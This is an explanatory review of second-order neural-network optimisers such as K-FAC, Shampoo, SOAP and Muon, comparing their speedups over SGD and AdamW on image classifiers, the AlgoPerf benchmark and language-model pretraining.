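- Small batches give a poor estimate of the Fisher matrix. With only 1,000 training images, Benzing computed the gradient and the Fisher matrix exactly, averaging over all labels. The natural gradient now beat ordinary gradient descent clearly, but K-FAC beat both.
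- K-FAC ignores links between layers. It also won against an exact method that ignored them, and in a network with a single layer, where there are none to ignore.

The single-layer network is a softmax whose logits are linear in the weights, so its Fisher matrix is exactly the Hessian. K-FAC's better performance must therefore come from how the methods use the curvature, not from a better estimate of it.

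Benzing traced the difference to the separate damping of the two factors. When K-FAC used correct damping, its advantage disappeared and it performed about as well as stochastic gradient descent. Martens and Grosse had suggested that K-FAC needs stronger damping because its matrix is inaccurate, but this suggestion cannot explain why K-FAC would outperform a method that uses the accurate matrix.

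Benzing's own explanation is that K-FAC approximates gradient descent on the outputs of each layer's neurons. Suppose we want a weight change ΔW that moves the layer's outputs on every example along their own negative gradient. One weight matrix cannot usually do this for all examples, so we settle for the least-squares solution, with a penalty on the size of ΔW. Up to constant factors, the answer is

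ΔW = −M(A + λI)⁻¹

Removing the factor B from K-FAC gives a method that Benzing calls FOOF. When each factor is damped separately and the damping is strong, B plus its damping is close to a multiple of the identity, so K-FAC's update resembles FOOF's.

FOOF omits B, which is the important factor for softmax models because it contains the information about the model's probabilities, including the average of H(p) at the output layer. The remaining factor, A, depends only on the layer's inputs. If FOOF does as well as K-FAC, then measuring steps by changes in probability contributes little to K-FAC's speed. Leaving out B also removes the division by small probabilities that makes natural gradient steps so large on examples the model gets badly wrong.

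Benzing tested this by removing B from K-FAC's updates during a K-FAC run while keeping the updates' length fixed. In every setting, the updates without B reduced the loss on the current batch at least as much as the full K-FAC updates. Over complete runs, FOOF usually trained faster than K-FAC, including on a larger image network, and each of its updates took about a third less time. The exception was a set of autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, where K-FAC did slightly better.

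Benzing tuned the step size and damping carefully for each method but held both constant throughout training. Martens and Grosse consider adaptive damping much more effective than a fixed amount, and an exact natural gradient with their safeguards might have done better. In *Studying K-FAC Heuristics by Viewing Adam through a Second-Order Lens*, Clarke and Hernández-Lobato combine Adam with damping and automatic learning rate selection to study how much such safeguards contribute on their own. Benzing also measured mainly training loss and did not test other methods with Kronecker factors.

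Later work supports part of Benzing's account. *ISAAC Newton* (Petersen, Sutter and colleagues, 2023) builds a preconditioner from each layer's inputs alone and reports that it is competitive with both first-order and second-order methods, even with small batches. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (Zhang, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) repeats the main comparison in simple two-layer models, where exact second-order methods again converged much more slowly and less stably than K-FAC.

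Zhang and colleagues explain this without treating K-FAC as an approximation. They derive its factors by asking which update lets a network's first layer learn useful features. In one problem, the target depends on a single direction in the input. After one ordinary gradient step with plentiful data, the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one is the mean of the input variances divided by their root mean square. If a tenth of the variances are 1 and the rest are 0.01, the cosine is only about 0.34. Multiplying by the inverse of A corrects the direction without using B, as Benzing's account would predict.

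B matters in their other problem, where the first layer of a linear network must learn the few combinations of inputs that determine several outputs. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the strongest combination has 1,000 times the squared effect of the weakest, ordinary gradient descent with a fixed learning rate can need at least 173 steps to halve its error. Their version of K-FAC, which uses both factors, halves the error in about one step at a learning rate of 0.6 or more, until noise in the data limits further progress. The guarantee holds only once the first layer is close to the right answer.

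Both problems use squared error, where B contains no softmax probabilities, so they cannot show whether the average of H(p) helps a classifier. In theory for very wide networks, the exact natural gradient also does better than K-FAC, the reverse of what Benzing found in experiments. *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that K-FAC converges linearly in two-layer networks, but its rate worsens when the inputs are strongly correlated, while the exact natural gradient's does not. Benzing trained networks of ordinary width, which such proofs do not cover.

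## How much has it sped up image classifiers and standard training benchmarks?

K-FAC has trained a standard ImageNet classifier in about 18 to 25% less time than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and Shampoo won a benchmark competition with training times 28% below those of an Adam-type baseline. These savings are useful but far smaller than the gains proved for small exact problems. A relative of Adam came close to matching Shampoo in the same competition, and one study with heavy tuning found that K-FAC did no better than SGD.

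### Steps, examples and time

An optimiser's speed can be measured by the number of steps it needs, the number of training examples it processes, or the elapsed time. The number of examples is the number of steps times the batch size, and researchers often count it in epochs, or full passes through the training data. The elapsed time is the number of steps times the time per step.

The three measures often give different results. If a method needs 61% as many steps as SGD but each step takes 1.3 times as long, it takes only 21% less time. A larger batch usually reduces the number of steps but increases the number of examples. Adding processors shortens the time without reducing the total computation. None of the three measures includes the runs used to find good settings.

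### K-FAC on ImageNet

Osawa, Tsuji and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Distributed Second-Order Optimization Using Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, tested whether K-FAC could make use of very large batches. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and chose new settings for each batch size. They measured accuracy on validation images, which the network did not train on.

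| Batch size | Epochs | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 35 | 10,948 | 75.1% |
| 16,384 | 35 | 2,737 | 75.2% |
| 32,768 | 45 | 1,760 | 75.3% |
| 65,536 | 60 | 1,173 | 75.0% |
| 131,072 | 100 | 978 | 75.0% |

Up to a batch size of 16,384, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps, so the total number of images processed stays the same. From 16,384 to 131,072, the batch size grows eightfold but the number of steps falls only 2.8-fold, so the run processes almost three times as many images.

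Osawa and colleagues took all their SGD results from other papers, so K-FAC's advantage depends on which result is used for comparison. At a batch size of 32,768, one SGD run reached 75.4% in 3,519 steps, twice as many as K-FAC took. Another reached 74.9% in 2,503 steps, and K-FAC took about 30% fewer. The training recipes also differed, because the K-FAC runs blended training images with one another and erased random patches, which affects accuracy with any optimiser.

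K-FAC had no clear advantage in training time. Osawa and colleagues used it to reach 74.9% accuracy in 10 minutes on 1,024 V100 GPUs. The fastest SGD result in their comparison reached 75.3% in 2 minutes on 3,456 V100s. SGD therefore used about 6,900 GPU-minutes and K-FAC about 10,200, although differences in software account for some of the gap.

In *Convolutional Neural Network Training with Distributed K-FAC*, Pauloski, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 for 55 epochs with K-FAC and for the usual 90 with SGD, using a batch size of 512 on 16 GPUs. Final accuracy was 76.4% with K-FAC and 76.2% with SGD. K-FAC passed 75.9%, the target set by the industry benchmark MLPerf, in epoch 43, and SGD passed it in epoch 76. Since the batch size was the same, K-FAC needed 43% fewer steps and 43% fewer examples to reach that target.

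Some of this saving may come from the learning rate schedule. Accuracy on ImageNet typically jumps when the learning rate drops, and the K-FAC schedule lowered it earlier. The comparison includes no SGD run on a 55-epoch schedule, so it does not show how much accuracy SGD would have lost by stopping sooner.

The time saved was smaller and depended on the number of GPUs and the network's size. In the table, each GPU handles 32 images per step, so the batch size grows with the number of GPUs. Pauloski and colleagues projected the times from ten measured epochs.

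| GPUs | Batch size | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 512 | 20.9% less | 18.4% less | 8.2% less |
| 32 | 1,024 | 19.7% less | 11.1% less | 7.6% less |
| 64 | 2,048 | 25.2% less | 15.1% less | 6.0% less |
| 128 | 4,096 | 23.5% less | 19.5% less | 4.9% less |
| 256 | 8,192 | 17.7% less | 9.7% less | 11.1% more |

Cutting 90 epochs to 55 would save 39% of the time if K-FAC and SGD epochs took equally long. The ResNet-50 figures therefore imply that a K-FAC epoch took 22 to 35% longer than an SGD epoch. For ResNet-152 on 256 GPUs, it took about 80% longer.

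Two parts of the K-FAC update explain the pattern. Each GPU computes the small matrices from its own images, so adding GPUs does not shorten this step, which takes about six times as long for ResNet-152 as for ResNet-50. The GPUs divide the work of finding the matrices' eigenvectors, but unevenly, because the matrices vary greatly in size. Going from 16 to 64 GPUs sped up the fastest GPU's share more than sixfold but the slowest GPU's share less than twofold, and all the other GPUs had to wait for the slowest.

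K-FAC's time saving also depends on reusing old matrices. On 64 GPUs, SGD trained ResNet-50 in 178 minutes. K-FAC took 152 minutes when it recomputed the eigenvectors every 100 steps, 128 minutes when it did so every 500 steps, and 124 minutes when it did so every 1,000 steps. But at the 1,000-step interval, accuracy fell to 75.5%, below the target. The runs in the table used the equivalent of the 500-step interval, or slightly more than one refresh per epoch.

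### The dispute over large batches

Ma, Montague and colleagues (2019) reach a much less favourable conclusion in *Inefficiency of K-FAC for Large Batch Size Training*. They trained two small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and an older network, AlexNet, on photographs of house numbers. For each batch size from 128 to 16,384, they tried 64 settings of K-FAC and 64 of SGD. They trained for more epochs with larger batches, from 100 to 800 on CIFAR-10, so that these runs would not have too few steps.

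They measured how much larger batches reduced the number of steps each method needed to reach a fixed loss or accuracy. Returns diminished for both methods from the smallest batches onwards, and more sharply for K-FAC. On CIFAR-10, large-batch SGD also reached higher accuracy than large-batch K-FAC in the same number of epochs. Counting steps leaves out the time K-FAC spends inverting matrices, so K-FAC would have done worse in a comparison of running time.

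Ma and colleagues compare each method with its own performance at a batch size of 128, which alone could make their results conflict with other studies. A method that goes from 1,000 steps to 100 has a speedup of 10, while one that goes from 10,000 to 500 has a speedup of 20 but still needs five times as many steps. This choice of baseline does not hide an advantage for K-FAC here, though, because SGD also made more progress per step in the large-batch runs.

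Differences between the experiments are a better explanation. A batch of 16,384 is a third of CIFAR-10 but only 1.3% of ImageNet, so an epoch of CIFAR-10 has only about three steps. K-FAC therefore has little time to build up its running averages before the network changes. Ma and colleagues also kept damping constant within each run, whereas Osawa and colleagues started with strong damping and reduced it a hundredfold, because they had found that the Fisher matrix changes rapidly during about the first 500 steps.

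The studies also used different baselines. K-FAC can gain an advantage when SGD runs with default or borrowed settings, and tuning SGD afresh at every batch size removes that advantage. The noisy quadratic model described earlier predicts a larger critical batch size for K-FAC, and Zhang, Li and colleagues found one in their own networks. The results of Ma and colleagues show that this prediction can fail even with extensive tuning. Together, the studies suggest that K-FAC can train a large image classifier in fewer epochs than the standard SGD recipe but does not reliably make better use of large batches.

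### The AlgoPerf competition

AlgoPerf is a competition for training algorithms that removes many of these differences. Entrants supply the optimiser and its settings but may not change the model, the data or the target. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first round, which had eight main tasks. Every run used eight V100 GPUs, and the organisers computed all results themselves, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. A run counted only if it reached a set validation score within a time limit.

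In the main contest, each entrant submitted one range or list of settings for all tasks. The organisers tried five settings per task and counted the fastest to reach the target. They repeated this five times with different random seeds and took the median time. Entrants chose their own batch sizes and were scored only on time, so the results don't directly measure savings in steps or examples.

Distributed Shampoo, an implementation of Shampoo for many GPUs, won. Schedule-Free AdamW, a version of Adam that averages the weights over time instead of following a planned decline in the learning rate, came second. The baseline was NAdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of momentum and a separate rule for shrinking the weights. The table gives the share of the time limit that each used.

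| Task | Baseline | Shampoo | Schedule-Free AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | missed | missed | missed |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Speech, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Predicting molecular properties | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
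| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The 28% figure is the average reduction in time over the eight tasks, calculated as a geometric mean. Kasimbeg and colleagues count a run that misses its target as reaching it at the time limit, so ResNet-50 counts as a tie. The savings ranged from 5% on one speech task to 57% on molecules. By the same calculation, Schedule-Free AdamW saved 26.6%, mostly because of its speed on translation.

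Shampoo's results on image classifiers were mixed. It trained the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, in less than half the baseline's time. On ResNet-50, the network used in the K-FAC studies, it reached the target accuracy of about 77.4% in at least one of the five repetitions but narrowly missed it in others. That target is well above the 75.9% in the work of Pauloski and colleagues. Only one entrant, which chose among several variants of Adam and SGD, reached the target reliably.

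### Results from 2026

The next version of AlgoPerf used newer hardware and added a language model as a ninth task. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report the results of its self-tuning contest, in which one group of settings must work for every task. Schedule-Free AdamW came first of 13 entries. The better of two Muon entries came sixth, and none of the entries was based on Shampoo or K-FAC.

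Ranking the entries by steps instead of time moved Muon up only from sixth place to fifth, so slow steps do not explain its position. No entry, including the two that used Muon, reached the ResNet-50 target. On the vision transformer, the second Muon entry needed about 152,000 steps, almost the same number as NAdamW, but took 7% more time.

Tuning explains more, because Muon can look much better or slightly worse than the Adam family depending on how much tuning the rules allow. Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 random settings of four optimisers on all nine tasks, giving higher scores to runs that reached the target faster. With the best settings for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. With the best single group of settings for all tasks, Muon scored 0.93 and NAdamW 0.99.

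Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared Muon with AdamW at equal data and at equal time. They trained vision transformers with 2.7 million parameters on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, for 100 epochs at a batch size of 128. They tried 23 settings for each optimiser, then ran the best one five times. At equal data, Muon's test loss was 11.5% lower than AdamW's and its accuracy was 6.8 percentage points higher. But with the standard code on one GPU, Muon processed images at about a third of AdamW's speed.

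Muon nevertheless did even better at equal time, with a validation loss about 40% lower than AdamW's. Muon was only a third of the way through its run when AdamW finished, so its loss must have risen considerably afterwards. This was probably due to overfitting, where a model becomes more confident on its training images and its mistakes on new images add more to the loss. Part of Muon's lead at equal time may therefore come from having trained for fewer epochs, and comparing accuracy would be more informative here.

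### Does preconditioning hurt accuracy on new data?

Faster training is of little use if the model does worse on new examples. When a model has more parameters than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the optimiser determines which one training finds. In *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) found that in linear regression the natural gradient can give lower test error when labels are noisy or when the true pattern lies in directions where the inputs vary little. Ordinary gradient descent does better when labels are clean and the pattern lies in directions where the inputs vary a lot.

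A model with two weights shows both effects. Suppose its two inputs are independent, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 0.01. The only training example has inputs of 1 and 0.1 and a target of 1. Starting from zero, ordinary gradient descent on squared error fits this example with weights of 0.99 and 0.099. Natural gradient descent, using the Fisher matrix for the whole population of inputs, fits it with weights of 0.5 and 5. The table gives the expected squared error on new inputs.

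| What produced the target of 1 | Ordinary | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| The first input, with a true weight of 1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| The second input, with a true weight of 10 | 1.96 | 0.5 |
| Noise, with both true weights zero | 0.98 | 0.5 |

Natural and ordinary gradient descent end at the same weights if the Fisher matrix comes from the training example alone, because every update is then a multiple of the training input, with or without damping. Practical optimisers estimate their matrices from training data, which is one reason not to expect large effects on test error in a linear model. The calculation does not apply directly to a softmax whose labels have probability 0 or 1, because no finite weights fit such labels exactly.

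K-FAC and SGD differed little in accuracy on ImageNet. Pauloski and colleagues found K-FAC 0.2 percentage points more accurate on ResNet-50 with 16 GPUs. With 64 GPUs and the 500-step interval, it was 0.3 points less accurate on ResNet-101 and 0.2 points less accurate on ResNet-152.

The form of damping mattered more. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 1,024, K-FAC reached 91.7% accuracy when Pauloski and colleagues damped its two factors separately and 92.9% when they damped the full product, compared with 92.7% for SGD. Benzing had traced K-FAC's low training loss to separate damping, so the version that trains fastest may not predict best. However, the two versions also differed in the overall strength of damping, so the cause of the accuracy difference is uncertain.

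In *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients*, Dash, Abdi and colleagues (2026) try to improve test error directly by combining Kronecker factors with a penalty on the length of the gradient. The penalty steers training toward flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights matter little. One version computes the penalty with an additional backward pass. Another needs less computation because it approximates the penalty's effect by damping each factor in proportion to its largest eigenvalue. If the proportion is 1%, for example, the inverse of a damped factor can enlarge one direction at most 101 times as much as another.

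Dash and colleagues report that their method trains faster and performs better on new data than SGD, AdamW and K-FAC, on both image and language tasks. Since it also beats plain K-FAC, the improvement must come from the added regularisation or other changes to the method, so it is not evidence that the natural gradient itself generalises better.

### How much of the gain comes from the softmax?

These experiments change the optimiser in many layers at once, so they cannot show how much of a speedup comes from measuring steps by changes in the softmax probabilities. The ImageNet studies are also a poor test of this effect because Osawa and colleagues and Pauloski and colleagues built their matrices from the observed labels, which gives a form of the empirical Fisher instead of the Fisher matrix. In addition, refreshing the eigenvectors only about once per epoch prevents the correction from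 following the current probabilities.

Some of the largest gains came on tasks without a softmax output. Shampoo took 35% less time than the baseline on MRI reconstruction, where the network predicts pixel values and the loss is the average absolute error. Schaipp (2025), in *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems*, found a similar advantage for models that learn to remove noise from simulated physical data. SOAP and Muon made the most progress per step. Their epochs took about 1.72 and 1.45 times as long as AdamW's, which greatly reduced their lead, but they still reached a lower final loss in the same time or less.

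Akhtar and colleagues used AdamW to train the output layer in both the Muon runs and the baseline runs of their image experiments, so Muon's advantage came from the hidden layers. Their results also fit poorly with the idea that Muon mainly helps rare classes. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had about 100 times as many images as the rarest, Muon raised overall accuracy by 7.4 points but accuracy on the rare classes by only 2.1.

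A direct test would keep the same optimiser in the hidden layers and change only the output layer's update, from the ordinary gradient to one preconditioned using the model's current probabilities. Benzing's comparison of K-FAC with and without the factor B comes closest, but it changed the updates in every layer.

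## How much has it sped up the pretraining of language models?

In most careful comparisons on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW needs about 1.1 to 1.4 times as much text or computation as Muon or SOAP to reach the same loss. In one study, the factor was above 2 in some settings. AdamW, long the usual choice for language models, is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A close approximation to the exact natural gradient cut the number of steps more than fivefold, but only with enormous batches, and it saved no running time. Developers have trained some very large models with Muon, but it doesn't use the Fisher matrix, so its success is weak evidence for the natural gradient.

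Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a large collection of text. The loss is the average cross-entropy per token. A loss of 3.25 means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is about 0.039. Researchers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter. This is called the Chinchilla ratio, after the model that made it popular, and longer runs are described as multiples of it.

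### The nearest test of the exact method

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested how few steps a language model needs if the optimizer uses the full Gauss-Newton matrix, which for a softmax with cross-entropy is the Fisher matrix. Their larger model had 150 million parameters, so the matrix would have about 2 × 10¹⁶ entries. They avoided building it by using the fact that the natural gradient step minimises a quadratic function of the weight change. Each step of their method has four parts:

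1. Replace the network with a linear approximation around the current weights, so that the logits change in proportion to the weight change.
2. Replace the cross-entropy of this linear model with a quadratic approximation. The minimum of the quadratic is the natural gradient step.
3. Search for that minimum with many small Muon steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens.
4. Move the real network's weights in the direction found, using a line search on the real loss to set the distance.

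Abreu and colleagues started every run from the same model, which they had briefly trained with AdamW. They counted the steps each method needed to reach a loss of 3.25, using batches so large that larger ones would hardly have reduced the count. The last column of the table shows the number of steps multiplied by the batch size.

| Method | Tokens per step | Steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
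| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | about 35 billion |

The full method took 54 steps, less than a fifth as many as SOAP and a sixteenth as many as Muon. But these counts leave out the inner steps. Each batch of 240 million tokens takes about 1,800 inner Muon steps, which must run one after another, for a total of about 99,000. Muon on its own needed only about 860 steps, and many processors could share the work of each. The experiment therefore measures how good the natural gradient's direction is, but the method doesn't shorten training. Abreu and colleagues also report that their code ran about 1.5 times slower than standard training.

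The method also saves no data compared with Muon at small batch sizes. Its inner steps use a frozen approximation of the network, whereas Muon, run with the same small batches on the real network, always uses up-to-date gradients. Abreu and colleagues treat the loss Muon reaches this way as the best their method could achieve.

The natural gradient starts to help at batch sizes much larger than many training runs use. When Abreu and colleagues trained the 150-million-parameter model on a fixed 3 billion tokens, the full method and SOAP performed similarly up to a batch size of about 4 million tokens, and the full method did better above that. With 120 million tokens per batch, it reached a loss of 3.45 in only 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. But with batches of 1.2 million tokens, AdamW reached 3.4 from the same amount of text.

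They also measured how the number of steps needed to reach a loss of 3.4 fell as batches grew. AdamW stopped improving at about 4 million tokens per batch. SOAP and Muon gained little beyond 12 million, while the full method was still improving at 40 million. This matches the earlier noisy quadratic model, in which better preconditioning raises the critical batch size.

### Which parts of the exact method matter

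The layerwise version of the method ignores curvature that links different layers, as most practical methods do. It needed 78 steps with half the batch size, compared with 54 for the full method. When the amount of text was fixed, it nearly matched the full method at batch sizes up to 40 million tokens. Most of the gap between SOAP and the full method must therefore come from how SOAP treats each layer, and better approximations within layers could close much of it.

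The other variant keeps the linear approximation of the network but uses the exact cross-entropy instead of a quadratic approximation. In softmax models, the quadratic approximation makes the natural gradient overshoot when the model is confidently wrong. Abreu and colleagues found that using the exact cross-entropy made little difference to the final loss, but only the quadratic version needed a line search to train stably. Controlling the step length thus seems to prevent most of the harm from the quadratic approximation.

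These results appear to conflict with Benzing's finding that K-FAC trains faster than the exact natural gradient. But Abreu and colleagues did not test K-FAC, and their method differs from Benzing's exact version in several ways, including its batch size and line search. Their method also doesn't solve the quadratic problem exactly. They found that it helped to start each inner search where the previous one ended, which suggests that the searches stopped short of the minimum. Stopping early may limit movement in directions of low curvature, much as damping does.

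### Eleven optimizers with equal tuning

Practical optimizers have to save data or time, and many of their reported savings depend on a poorly tuned baseline. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, changed only AdamW's learning rate in a widely used training recipe for a model of about 100 million parameters. This made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matches the speedup over AdamW claimed for most new optimizers.

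Their study, which first appeared in 2025, compares AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change helped. They did this for each of six combinations of model size and amount of text. Copying settings from one optimizer to another would have made the comparison unfair, because even similar optimizers can need very different settings. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer based on the signs of the gradient's entries.

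The speedup here is the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer used. On models of up to 520 million parameters, the methods that multiply the gradient by matrices, including Muon and SOAP, had speedups of about 1.3, and no method exceeded 1.4. Methods that rescale each gradient entry separately averaged less than 1.2.

At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup from Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1×. NAdamW, the Adam variant used as the baseline in AlgoPerf, did about as well. The lower loss did not improve scores on ten standard tests of language and reasoning. After 193 billion tokens, the average score was 67.2% with AdamW, 67.0% with Muon and 66.7% with NAdamW. Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs with Muon and AdamW that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio.

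The advantage of the matrix methods shrank as models grew larger, but it grew with the number of training tokens per parameter. Muon led at one to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix method, overtook it at eight times. Wen and colleagues suggest that the running averages of squared gradients in SOAP and Kron, which Muon lacks, become more useful in long runs.

These speedups are measured in tokens rather than time. Wen and colleagues justify this by citing earlier work in which a good implementation kept the extra time per step below 10%. If each step takes 10% longer, a 1.4x speedup in tokens is about a 1.27x speedup in time, and a 1.1x speedup in tokens saves no time.

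### Do the gains fade as models grow?

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the speedup shrinks as models grow. They trained Llama-type models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much computation as Muon, SOAP or Shampoo at every size. They argue that the gains shrink only if researchers choose the wrong settings for the larger models, which take too much computation to tune directly.

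Their method tunes each optimizer on the smallest model and then adjusts the settings by formula as the network gets wider. The formula for the learning rate comes from a theory called μP, which requires one step to change each layer's outputs by about the same amount at any width. For Muon, this makes the learning rate proportional to

√(number of outputs / number of inputs)

For a square weight matrix, the rate therefore stays the same at any width. Adam's learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/width.

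The difference also affects weight decay. In the usual implementation, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay setting. Qiu and colleagues found that the best amount of shrinkage per step is roughly inversely proportional to the network's width for all the optimizers they tested. With AdamW, a constant decay setting achieves this because the learning rate falls with width. With Muon, a constant setting doesn't, so tripling the width without changing the settings makes the shrinkage about three times too strong.

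Getting these rules wrong removed the gains. With constant learning rates and weight decay, the advantage of all three methods fell quickly as models grew. When Qiu and colleagues scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by the rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1.

This may explain part of the decline Wen and colleagues found. For larger models, they adjusted AdamW's weight decay but changed only the learning rate for Muon, because one decay setting had been nearly optimal for Muon in all the small runs. They also predicted the settings for 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models, and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. Their largest network was three times as wide as their smallest, so Muon's weight decay could have been too strong. It is uncertain how much this worsened Muon's results, because Muon's learning rate also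 affects the shrinkage.

Small tuning errors matter because the loss falls very slowly as computation grows. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates that the loss is proportional to computation raised to a power as small as −0.05. At that exponent, increasing the speedup from 1.1 to 1.4 lowers the loss by only about 1.2%.

The evidence for steady gains is somewhat stronger for models of this size, because Qiu and colleagues checked their settings on the larger models. Doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay gave equal or worse results with all four optimizers. But they trained only at 20 tokens per parameter and left the optimizer's own operations out of their measure of computation. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, so their results do not rule out a decline in much larger models.

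### Scaling laws for optimizers

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and number of training tokens D. Extrapolating such laws could in principle settle how large the speedup is, but Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* that fitting a separate law for each optimizer is unreliable. The usual law has five constants, and very different combinations of them fit the same runs almost equally well. When the team refitted the law, leaving out one AdamW run at a time, one constant averaged about 5,000 with a standard deviation of about 4,600. Predictions far beyond the tested sizes, such as the one for Muon at 7 billion parameters, therefore deserve little confidence.

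They propose a law in which all optimizers share the five constants and differ only in two factors:

loss = A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β + E

Here ρ_N multiplies the effective size of the model and ρ_D multiplies the effective amount of text. Both equal 1 for AdamW. If another optimizer has ρ_N = 1 and ρ_D = 2, AdamW needs twice as much text to match it.

Volkova and colleagues fitted the law to more than 250 runs on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. The models were of two types, OLMo and Llama, each trained on its own dataset. The values of ρ_N were all close to 1, so the optimizers differed mainly in how efficiently they used text. The last column comes from a separate fit that replaces the amount of text with running time on eight H100 processors. Scion is a close relative of Muon.

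| Optimizer | Text factor, OLMo | Text factor, Llama | Time factor, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.73 | 1.26 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 | 1.44 |

Some of these factors are much larger than the speedups in the other studies. Longer training is one likely reason, since Wen and colleagues also found larger gains with more text per parameter. The factors also differ between the two types of network, so no single figure describes an optimizer. The time factors are smaller because the matrix methods take longer per step. Muon's benefit is larger than its time factor suggests, though, because the same fit also gave it a model-size factor of 1.22. Volkova and colleagues warn that the time results depend heavily on software and hardware.

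The shared law assumes that each optimizer's factors are the same at every model size, so its good fit is only indirect evidence that the gains persist in larger models. But in one test, after being fitted to models below 1 billion parameters, it predicted the losses of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with less than half the error of the separate laws.

### Small batches and long runs

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) report less favourable results for the matrix methods in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters. The most consistent winner was AdEMAMix, which uses no matrices and adds a second, slower running average of past gradients to AdamW.

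With batches of only 16,000 tokens, a version of Muon did best on the shortest runs. As training continued, AdamW caught up with both Muon and SOAP, and AdEMAMix took the lead. On the 720-million-parameter model, with batches of 1 million tokens, AdEMAMix and MARS, an Adam variant designed to reduce gradient noise, did best. SOAP beat AdamW up to about the Chinchilla ratio but fell behind it in the longest run, which used about 48 billion tokens.

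Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement between their results and those of Semenov and colleagues mainly to batch size. AdEMAMix and MARS average out gradient noise, which helps most when batches are small, and Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. For the 720-million-parameter model, which Semenov and colleagues trained with larger batches, they attribute it to tuning instead. Semenov and colleagues trained that model with learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues found that 520-million-parameter models did best at 0.004 to 0.008.

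Batch size alone can't explain weak results with Muon and SOAP, because Qiu and colleagues found a speedup of 1.4 for both with batches of only about 130,000 tokens. They did not test AdEMAMix or MARS, which might have done even better.

Semenov and colleagues give two further examples of how details of the training recipe can change the ranking. The original version of Muon applies no weight decay to the hidden layers, and adding it greatly improved the loss at all three model sizes they tested. They also repeated a comparison from the paper that introduced SOAP, using a model with 583 million parameters. When they lowered the final learning rate, increased the weight decay and removed an extra penalty from the loss, AdamW did better than SOAP.

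### Refinements of Shampoo

KL-Shampoo performs about as well as Muon. Sun and Wei compared the two on four small models, along with their own variant, Pro-KLShampoo. They had noticed that KL-Shampoo's matrices have a few large eigenvalues and many small ones of nearly equal size, so Pro-KLShampoo tracks the larger matrix in detail along only a limited number of directions (128 in these tests) and applies a Muon-style update to the rest. The table shows the final losses on new text.

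| Model | AdamW | Muon | KL-Shampoo | Pro-KLShampoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 3.494 | 3.284 | 3.280 | 3.275 |
| GPT-2, 350 million | 3.206 | 3.041 | 3.040 | 3.034 |
| Llama, 134 million | 3.087 | 3.054 | 3.050 | 3.034 |
| Llama, 450 million | 2.825 | 2.758 | 2.765 | 2.747 |

At its best setting for each model, Pro-KLShampoo reached KL-Shampoo's final loss in 2 to 13% less time. On the GPT-2 models, most of the saving came from faster steps, because the method avoids decomposing the largest matrices. On the Llama models, the saving came from needing fewer steps.

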